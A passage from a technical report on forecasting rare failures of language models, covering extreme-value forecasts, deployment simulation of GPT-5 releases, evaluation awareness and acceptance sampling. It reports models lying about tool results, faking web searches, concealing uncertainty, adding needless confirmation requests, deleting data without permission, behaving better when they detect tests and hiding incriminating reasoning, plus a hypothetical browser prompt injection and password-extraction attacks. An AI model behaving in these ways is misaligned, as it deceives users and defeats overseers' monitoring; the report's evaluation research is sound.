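The straight-line forecasts of worst-query misuse risk were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain this by splitting the error, forecast minus actual worst score, into parts:

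error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is present even if the tail is straight. An evaluator plots the highest of 1,000 scores as if one prompt in 1,000 reached it, but such a score is usually rarer than that. The discrepancy is largest for the highest scores, so the fitted line climbs too fast. The method regresses rarity on score, which makes the line steeper still. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast equals the expected worst score of a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. In the invented example, this would roughly double the forecast probability.

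The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail. The line overshoots if high scores thin out faster than in an exponential tail, and it tends to fall short if they thin out more slowly.

The occupancy term lowers the forecast relative to the truth when the test set contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt and the deployment does. If such prompts make up a share ε of traffic, the probability of this is:

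(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

Suppose 1 prompt in 20,000 is dangerous, the test set has 1,000 prompts, and the deployment has 100,000. There is a 94% chance that the test set contains no dangerous prompts but the deployment contains at least one. In that case, the ten highest test scores contain no information about the dangerous prompts, and fitting a different line through those scores cannot help.

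Tests on real prompts gave mixed results. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured five scores, including reply length and toxicity. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five. They attribute much of this overestimation to scores that approach an upper limit, because a straight-line forecast continues past it.

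They then took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. A developer therefore can't rely on the usual overestimate as a safety margin. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

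### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast works better. Their training objective, the forecastability loss, is the squared difference between the forecast and actual scores, summed over the highest-scoring deployment prompts with weights w:

loss = Σ w_j × (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²

At each training step, they randomly split a pool of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They fit the line to the ten highest test scores, compare it with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss. A model can easily become more predictable by failing more often on ordinary prompts. The researchers therefore block the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk, and add a penalty to preserve the model's other behaviour.

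The first experiment was a password game. The system prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, a one-token password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few contained attack strings optimised by a search algorithm. The researchers chose the proportions so that 44 test prompts would rarely include an optimised attack and 891 deployment prompts nearly always would. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly not to leak, or correcting its forecasts afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than 20.

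Both kinds of training also lowered the leak probability of the worst prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude. Password leaks became so unlikely that forecasting them more accurately had little practical value.

The second experiment used a small grid on which an agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps. About 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps, and the rest had none. The risk score was regret, which is how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 for direct training. After a simple correction to the forecasts, it fell by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for direct training. Worst-case regret fell to about 29% of its original value, compared with 38% for direct training.

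Extending the method to natural prompts went less well. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the toxic WildChat prompts, forecasts improved in all 12 runs. But the models had collapsed and began almost every reply with asterisks, so the researchers do not count these runs as evidence. A later version put tighter limits on how far training could change the model. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Even if this training works on large models, a later update could undo its effect.

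### What the line assumes

The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. If the ten highest scores all come from one user who kept rewording a single request, the line is effectively based on one observation. Taking only one prompt per user avoids this.

A difference between test and deployment traffic is more dangerous, and Jones and colleagues did not study it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the two can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that differ by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, a new kind of prompt that makes up a fraction 2/n of the traffic is enough to spoil a forecast for n prompts.

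If high-risk prompts may be up to ten times as common in deployment as in the test set, a developer can allow for this by making the forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the invented example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 0.28% to 0.90%. A multiplier of any size cannot account for kinds of prompts that never appear in the test traffic.

The tail also has to stay straight well beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption partly by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls regularly as training grows. The analogy is suggestive but far from a proof. Even if the Gumbel assumption holds, the tail may not be straight. Normally distributed scores belong to the Gumbel family, but their tail bends downwards, so a long extrapolation will overshoot. An evaluator with 10,000 scored prompts can check for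 this by fitting the line to 1,000 of them and forecasting the highest score among the rest, although a good result is only weak evidence about rarer prompts.

Errors in the measured probabilities also matter, because the method selects the highest ones, which tend to be overestimates. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. There is a 97% chance that at least one prompt will appear to have a probability of 5% or more. The evaluator will then fit a rising line to noise. Sampling new answers to the top-scoring prompts removes most of this bias, and the methods in the previous section can estimate their probabilities more efficiently.

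Finally, the line describes only one version of the model, so after an update the evaluator must score the test prompts again and fit a new line. This takes little compute for 1,000 prompts if each probability needs only one pass.

### A new tool and a new group of users

Suppose the failure in the invented example is sending a customer's private data to a stranger. The developer forecasts a worst-query risk of 0.28% for 100,000 prompts, then gives the model a web browser. One request in 20,000 now leads the model to a page with hidden instructions, which it follows half the time.

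Among 100,000 requests, about five will lead to such a page, and there is a 99% chance of at least one. The worst-query risk is now 50%, about 180 times the forecast. If the developer reruns the 1,000 test prompts with the browser switched on, there is a 95% chance that none of them leads to such a page, in which case the new line will look just like the old one. The developer would need about 60,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including one that leads to such a page.

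A new group of users can cause the same error without any change to the model. Suppose the browser is never added, but a new customer's staff begin to send 0.1% of all prompts, and one in 20 of those prompts has an elicitation probability of 50%. Overall, 1 in 20,000 prompts is again risky. This time, even a million prompts from the old traffic would not reveal the risk, because none of them came from the new customer. But 59 prompts drawn at random from the new customer's traffic would have a 95% chance of including a risky one. Developers should therefore test new tools and new groups of users separately, instead of waiting for them to turn up in a general sample.

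### When the worst prompt matters more than the average

The riskiest prompt matters most when someone can send it again. In the browser example, the hidden instructions add 2.5 failures per 100,000 turns to the average rate, but an attacker who knows which page works can send the model there repeatedly and will succeed half the time. The invented models A and B from the first section have the same average failure rate, yet an attacker who has found the riskiest prompt needs about 10,000 attempts on average with model A and two with model B.

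For minor failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as a wrong date in a summary, the average rate is more useful than the worst-query risk because it determines how many users the failures affect.

If a single failure would be catastrophic, the developer also needs to know the aggregate risk. Jones and colleagues found that this risk can be high even when no individual prompt is very risky, as with model A.

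## Forecasting a new version's failure rates before release

An evaluator can't measure a new version's failure rate in use before release, but can forecast it from users' conversations with the previous version. In deployment simulation, the evaluator has the unreleased model write new replies in those conversations and uses the share of failures among them as the forecast. Williams and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series by comparing the forecasts with the rates they later measured in use.

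### The procedure

A simulation has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody has tracked before, and add any important ones to the list of categories.
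4. Freeze the grader's prompt for each category and measure the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

In the notation of the first section, the forecast combines the new model's elicitation probabilities p(x) with the old version's traffic shares D(x). It will be wrong if users change what they ask, or if the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product.

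The conversations also contain the old model's replies. If a user has sent three messages, the candidate model reads the old model's first two replies and writes only the third. In real use it would have written all three, and the user might have responded differently. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

### Forecasts for three releases

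The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast the failure rates of each of the last three releases from conversations with the one before it. They made 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 categories of failure in each release. The 40 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

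Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some categories are far more common than others, and any forecast that gets those differences roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. In GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts were about 150 times as common as reasoning in which the model noted that it was in an evaluation. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have done about as well as the simulation. The published rates give a correlation of about 0.87 for the reused rates and 0.88 for the simulation, with a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both.

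The simulation did better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. For nine categories of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real conversations selected because earlier models had failed on them. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The simulation was wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

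Three of the selected prompts' six misses were ties, in which none of the models produced extremist content, so the test didn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues counted these as wrong, which is defensible because a test that never registers a failure can't warn of an increase. But without the ties the gap is much smaller, with the simulation right in 9 of 10 cases and the selected prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the selected prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight.

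### Comparison with the previous version's rates

Before they looked at GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests publicly. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed count of K failures in N turns:

loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

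The table shows nine of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 turns. The last column is the simulation's loss minus the loss from reusing GPT-5.2's rate, multiplied by 100,000. A lower loss is better, so a positive number means the simulation did worse.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 rate | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
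| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | +3.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |

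Across all 20 categories, the differences sum to +64.6, so the simulation did slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better). The Decoder's news report on the study, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, omits this result. It also presents the 92% figure (12 of 13) as if it applied to all 20 categories, for which the equivalent figure is 84%.

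The test result depended largely on three categories. The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it lost that advantage on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The other 17 categories add only 5.4 to the total. The loss gives little weight to rare failures, however serious, so the forecast for extremist content hardly affected the result even though it was too low by a factor of 3.5.

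Williams and colleagues also compared the errors as ratios. By that measure, the simulation was more accurate than GPT-5.2's rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This split favours the simulation because the old rate is, by definition, wrong by at least that factor in the first group and by less in the second. A developer also doesn't know before release which failures will change.

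### What the researchers fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. (They measured outcomes from 12 to 26 March, which they describe as 7 to 21 days after deployment. That implies a release on 5 March, so one of the dates is probably slightly off.) They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes on 21 April.

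Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the rates implied by the selected prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The p-values at each stage were:

| Stage | Simulation against GPT-5.2's rates | Simulation against selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
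| Forecasts of 20 April, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that the researchers chose them to get a favourable result. Even so, the 0.047 comes from an analysis they changed after seeing the outcomes, and they do not treat it as confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones they registered before release, passed neither test.

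The forecasts from selected prompts were also a weak baseline for the simulation. Williams and colleagues converted test scores into failure rates by fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models. Three of the nine categories account for 97% of the simulation's advantage. In two of these, GPT-5.4 had not failed on any of the selected prompts, so the fitted lines predicted almost no failures in use. The predicted rate for help with non-violent crime was 0.7 per 100,000, compared with an actual rate of 11.4, and the predicted rate for extremist content was 0.1, compared with 4.6.

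### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches described in the first section. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The failure became three times as common as it had been in GPT-5.2, while a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected it to become much rarer.

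Williams and colleagues trace such errors to two sources with the help of an arrow notation. The model that writes the replies stands to the left of the arrow, and the deployment that supplied the conversations stands to the right. "5.4 → 5.2" therefore means that GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, which is how they made the forecast. After release they could also run "5.4 → 5.4", in which GPT-5.4 regenerates replies to its own conversations. The forecast error is then a product of two ratios:

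forecast / real rate = (5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4) / real rate

The first ratio is the conversation-distribution error. Both sides use the same model and simulated environment, so any difference beyond chance must come from the conversations. The second ratio is the environment error. The model and the source of the conversations are the same on both sides, and the difference comes from the simulation itself, perhaps because a simulated web search returns something the real one would not.

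If using older conversations doubles the estimated rate and simulating the environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to sample replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since addressed this.

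Engineers can work on the larger source of error, which is encouraging, but this result comes from four similar models released within about seven months. A new tool or a new group of users could easily make the conversation-distribution error the larger one, and the researchers warn against applying their results to such changes. More recent conversations might also have made the forecasts more accurate. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January, so they were roughly 6 to 15 weeks older than the traffic they were used to predict, and failure rates can vary a lot from week to week within one deployment.

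### Checking the simulation on the old version

A developer can't run the "5.4 → 5.4" check before GPT-5.4 has users, but it can run the same check on the version already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes doing this for GPT-5.5. The median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools.

Some of this error is sampling noise. If the simulation contains k₁ failures and real traffic contains k₂, and the true rates are equal, the ratio of the measured rates will fall within a factor of

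e^(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

about 90% of the time. With 10 failures in each sample, that factor is 2.1, and with 100 in each it is 1.26. OpenAI found that noise could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI now forecasts changes in failure rates by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, instead of with the old model's real rate. The ratio between the two simulated rates is still correct if the simulated environment halves both. But if the environment suppresses a failure only in the new model, the ratio is wrong, and checking the old model will not reveal the error.

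On this basis, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, would produce disallowed sexual content about 70 times per 100,000 turns, about 40% more often than GPT-5.5. It reported four changes as significant across both kinds of failure. But it tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so one or two of the four could easily be due to chance.

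The card does not score the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had since changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the old pipeline running until they have scored its forecasts, which would also give them a longer record of forecast accuracy.

### Models that can tell they are in a test

A test will underestimate the failure rate if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. Let a be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, r₁ its failure rate on those, and r₀ its failure rate on the rest:

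measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose a model fails 2 times per 100,000 turns when it classifies a prompt as a test and 10 times per 100,000 otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, the test will measure about 2.1 failures per 100,000 turns. In ordinary traffic, where it mistakes 5% of prompts for tests, the rate will be 9.6. A larger test sample would not reduce this underestimate. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

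Because simulated conversations begin with real users' messages, they should contain fewer clues. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, when asked, labels the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning text mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests, none in capability tests |
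| The reasoning text considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were typical giveaways in the other tests. In real traffic, the false alarms came mostly from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

None of these measures captures awareness directly. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, and the last two rows miss anything that the model leaves out of its reasoning text. The problem also seems to be growing. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much more often mentioned being evaluated than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

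The comparison was also easier than a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it may become suspicious if it detects that those replies are not its own. A developer could test for this by running the same three measures on the candidate's simulated replies.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

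Simulation is harder for agents because their next step depends on what their tools return. A developer can rarely reconstruct every file and web service as it was during the original task. It also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since the model might cause the damage that the simulation is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' work with the coding agent Codex, all from a subset for which they had the complete code. The simulator received four aids:

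- the record of the original task, so that it could return the same result for an identical request;
- a copy of the code from that time, on which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool requests and results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two versions of an agent's final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so another judge might have found differences that this one missed. In OpenAI's later test, with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the judge picked the simulated version 42% of the time.

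A simulation can produce realistic transcripts and still get the failure rate wrong. If the new model takes a different approach to a task, the original record is less useful and the simulator has to invent more. OpenAI's evidence on the accuracy of simulated rates is encouraging but limited. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks, the simulated rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of its use inside OpenAI found increases of similar size. However, some of the simulated tasks came from employees' work with a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which a developer would not have when making an earlier forecast.

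OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most recent result. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning text. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour partly from its reasoning text. If it did the same for Astra, some of the drop in flags may have occurred because misaligned behaviour was harder to detect, not because it was less frequent.

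### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't access private ChatGPT conversations. The best-known public alternative is WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat can give a developer a rough picture of which failures are common, but it isn't reliable enough to approve an update.

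Outsiders usually lack the model's reasoning text as well. When the graders worked without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. Without the reasoning text, a grader has little chance of noticing that the model left its uncertainty out of the answer.

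WildChat is a poor guide to failures that involve tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the rest. This must be a different kind of average from the 3.6, since those six make up most of the misaligned-behaviour categories. One exception was calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which appeared at a rate similar to that in real use.

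Sheahan and Carroll also applied the method to 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether replies were misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, and the two methods ranked them nearly identically. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge gave almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Nobody has checked the simulated rates for the other companies' models against those companies' private traffic.

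### Failures too rare to simulate

Simulation can reveal only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling, but add that this will not help with failures that depend on a new ability that the old conversations never use. Even failures that the old conversations can produce may be missed if the developer simulates too few conversations. The researchers note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it appears is about 10%, and the developer would have to simulate 30 million conversations to raise that to 95%.

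## Deciding how much testing an update needs

Even with a good forecast, a developer has to decide how many of a new version's turns to grade before release and how many failures to tolerate among them. Factories make the same decision about batches of parts. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests n items and accepts the batch if at most c of them are defective. If failures are rare and independent, a version with failure rate r passes with probability:

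P(pass) = Σ e^(−nr) × (nr)^k / k!, summed over k = 0 to c

The plan's operating characteristic curve plots this probability against r. The table gives points on the curves for three plans with a limit of 1 failure per 100,000 turns.

| True rate, per 100,000 | 300,000 turns, no failures allowed | 775,000 turns, 3 allowed | 1.7 million turns, 10 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 99% | over 99.9% |
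| 0.2 | 55% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 46% | 76% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

All three plans wrongly pass a model exactly at the limit 5% of the time, but they differ in how often they reject good models. If the developer allows no failures, a model whose failure rate is one-fifth of the limit still has a 45% chance of rejection. Allowing three failures in 775,000 turns cuts that to about 7%. A developer who often sees good updates rejected may start to ignore the test, so the extra grading is usually worthwhile.

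Bad updates take fewer turns to test than the table suggests, because the developer can stop testing at the fourth failure. At a true rate of 5 per 100,000, the fourth failure occurs after about 80,000 turns on average. Stopping early to accept a version is safe only if the test plan allows for it.

Grader errors and clustered failures can both make a test unreliable. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless turns and nobody reviews the flags, the three-failure plan has a 95% chance of rejecting even a model that never fails. Clustering makes the test too lenient. If failures come in groups of five from the same user, 300,000 turns from a model at the failure limit contain only 0.6 groups on average, which raises the chance of seeing no failures from 5% to 55%.

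The limit has to come from a judgement about harm. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a separate limit for each kind of critical failure, and a system must meet all of them before its usefulness is weighed against its cost. The limits depend on where the model is used, so a research assistant whose users can check its sources is allowed to fail more often than an offline assistant in a clinic.

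### Old and new versions on the same prompts

For common, less serious failures, the developer may only need to know whether the update is worse than the version it replaces. Running both versions on the same prompts can answer this with fewer turns. Suppose they answer the same 500,000 prompts once each:

| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 40 | 10 |
| Old version passes | 25 | 499,925 |

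The failure rate has risen from 10 to 13 per 100,000. If we treated the results as two separate samples, the one-sided p-value would be about 8%. McNemar's test uses only the 35 prompts on which the versions differ, of which 25 are new failures and 10 are repaired ones. If the two failure rates were equal, each of these prompts would be equally likely to be either. The chance of at least 25 new failures would then be only 0.8%, so the update is probably worse.

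In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied this test to models compressed to run faster, using up to 25,282 benchmark questions per model. One version of Llama-3.1 8B stored its record of the text so far in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. It got wrong 1,241 questions that the original had answered correctly, and answered correctly 1,042 that the original had got wrong. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but the p-value was about 0.00002. Pairing reduced the standard error of the difference from about 0.44 percentage points to 0.19.

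Another compressed version lost 1,095 correct answers and gained 1,106, so its accuracy hardly changed even though 8.7% of the questions switched between right and wrong. The total number of rare failures can also stay the same while the failures themselves change. For example, two versions may each fail on 50 of 500,000 prompts but share only five of those failures. McNemar's test would show no difference between them, because there are 45 changes in each direction. But if the 45 new failures all concern invoices, the product is much worse for a company that uses the model for invoices.

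Testing each category separately can reveal this. For a third compressed version, the overall test was not significant (p = 0.21), but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model lost 17 correct answers and gained 4. A test of the worst benchmark, corrected for having selected it, gave p = 0.014. Kübler and colleagues flag a version if any of three such tests is significant at the 5% level. They acknowledge that this guarantees only a false-alarm rate below 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations.

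#### Random changes in pairs

Results on some prompts switch between success and failure even when the model is unchanged. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model with the same command, 331 answers switched, 163 for the worse and 168 for the better. They had turned off random sampling, but small rounding errors can still alter an answer. Moving the model to different hardware changed 2.7% of the scores.

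Random sampling causes many more changes. Model B from the first section fails half the time on a few risky prompts. If it fails on 100 prompts in one run, we would expect an identical copy to fail on 50 of those and 50 others, so 100 results would change without any change to the model. Model A's risk is spread thinly over many prompts, so its two runs would share almost no failures.

McNemar's test remains valid in both cases, as long as the prompts are independent, because random changes are equally likely in either direction. But a count of changed results cannot show that an update altered the model's behaviour. An evaluator needs to run the old version twice to see how many results change by chance, and to sample a prompt repeatedly to find out whether that prompt has become riskier.

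Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose result never changes over ten randomised runs of the original model. This removed almost half of one large benchmark and kept 89% of the changes caused by the 8-bit version described above. Dropping these questions is dangerous when measuring rare failures, because an update can introduce failures on the prompts that the old version always handled well.

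### How much evidence from the old version counts

Suppose the old version had no severe failures in a million graded turns, and the limit for the new one is again 1 per 100,000. On the strictest view, every update resets the count to zero, so the new version needs its own 300,000 turns without a severe failure. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) finds this view in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions.

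They consider it too strict. A small change can drastically reduce reliability, but they argue that this is rare, so the old record is still relevant and the hard part is deciding how much weight to give it. Their examples are vehicles and nuclear plants. There is less reason to be confident that such drops are rare in language models, since a few words in a system prompt were enough to make Claude Code worse at coding.

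#### A discounted record

A developer can instead count each old turn as a fraction of a new one. At a weight of 10%, the million old turns count as 100,000, and the new version needs another 200,000 clean turns. At 20% it needs 100,000, and at 30% it needs none, so the choice of weight can determine whether anyone tests the update.

Past updates give a rough idea of how much weight to give the old version's data. Using GPT-5.2's failure rates to predict GPT-5.4's gave a median error of a factor of about 1.5. If changes between versions are roughly lognormal, this corresponds to a relative standard error of about 60%, similar to that of a rate estimated from three failures. Thirty failures in a million old turns would then count as about three in 100,000, a weight of about 10%. Grading more of the old version's turns would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the update.

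#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Both approaches leave out what the developer believes about the update itself. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor has to express such beliefs as a full probability distribution over failure rates, which is very hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, which safety engineers developed for systems such as reactor protection, the assessor only has to state a few beliefs. The assessor then considers every distribution consistent with them and reports the worst result.

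Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extend the method to a new system that the assessor believes is no worse than the old one. Here is their calculation with failure rates typical of this subject:

1. The assessor is 99% confident that the old version fails at most once in 100,000 turns, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse.
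2. At most 1% of the probability lies with a bad old version, so the assessor must be at least 89% confident that the new version also meets the limit. The method assumes that it is exactly at the limit in that case.
3. The method places the other 11% on the rate that gives the worst result. A very high rate would be almost impossible after a clean test, and a very low one would do no harm. For a test of 1,000 turns, the worst choice is about 105 per 100,000.
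4. If all 1,000 turns are clean, the probability of that bad rate falls from 11% to 4.2%. The expected failure rate is 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 105, or about 5.4 per 100,000.

For rare failures, the formula in the paper simplifies to:

worst-case expected rate ≈ p + δ/n, where δ × e^δ = (1 − M)/(e × M)

Here p is the old version's limit, n is the number of clean turns, and M is the 89% from step 2. The next table shows how the result depends on the assessor's belief that the update is no worse.

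| Confidence that the update is no worse | Expected rate after 1,000 clean turns, per 100,000 | After 100,000 clean turns |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.7 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 30 | 1.29 |
| 10% | 117 | 2.16 |

After a small test, the estimated failure rate depends mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely would expect about 100 failures per 100,000 turns after 1,000 clean turns, rather than 5.4. After 100,000 clean turns, the earlier belief matters much less.

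Salako and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past. By that standard, 90% confidence is hard to defend for a chatbot. Eight of the nine failure categories tabulated in the previous section had higher measured rates in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. Those nine were not randomly selected from the 20 that OpenAI tracked, and some of the increases were small, but a developer would need a much better record to claim 90%.

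The method also cannot bring the expected rate below the old version's limit of 1 per 100,000, however many clean turns the new version completes. Littlewood and colleagues show that this floor disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old system is perfect. Such confidence may be reasonable for a short, thoroughly checked program that shuts down a reactor, but it is implausible for a language model, which gives some probability to a vast number of possible answers.

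Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old version's distribution of possible failure rates as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. An improvement can turn a terrible system, which testing would have exposed, into a mediocre one that passes. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 10,000 tests without a failure is 13.8 per 100,000, whereas reusing the old distribution gives 8.3. After 100,000 such tests, the worst-case rate is about three times the rate from the old distribution.

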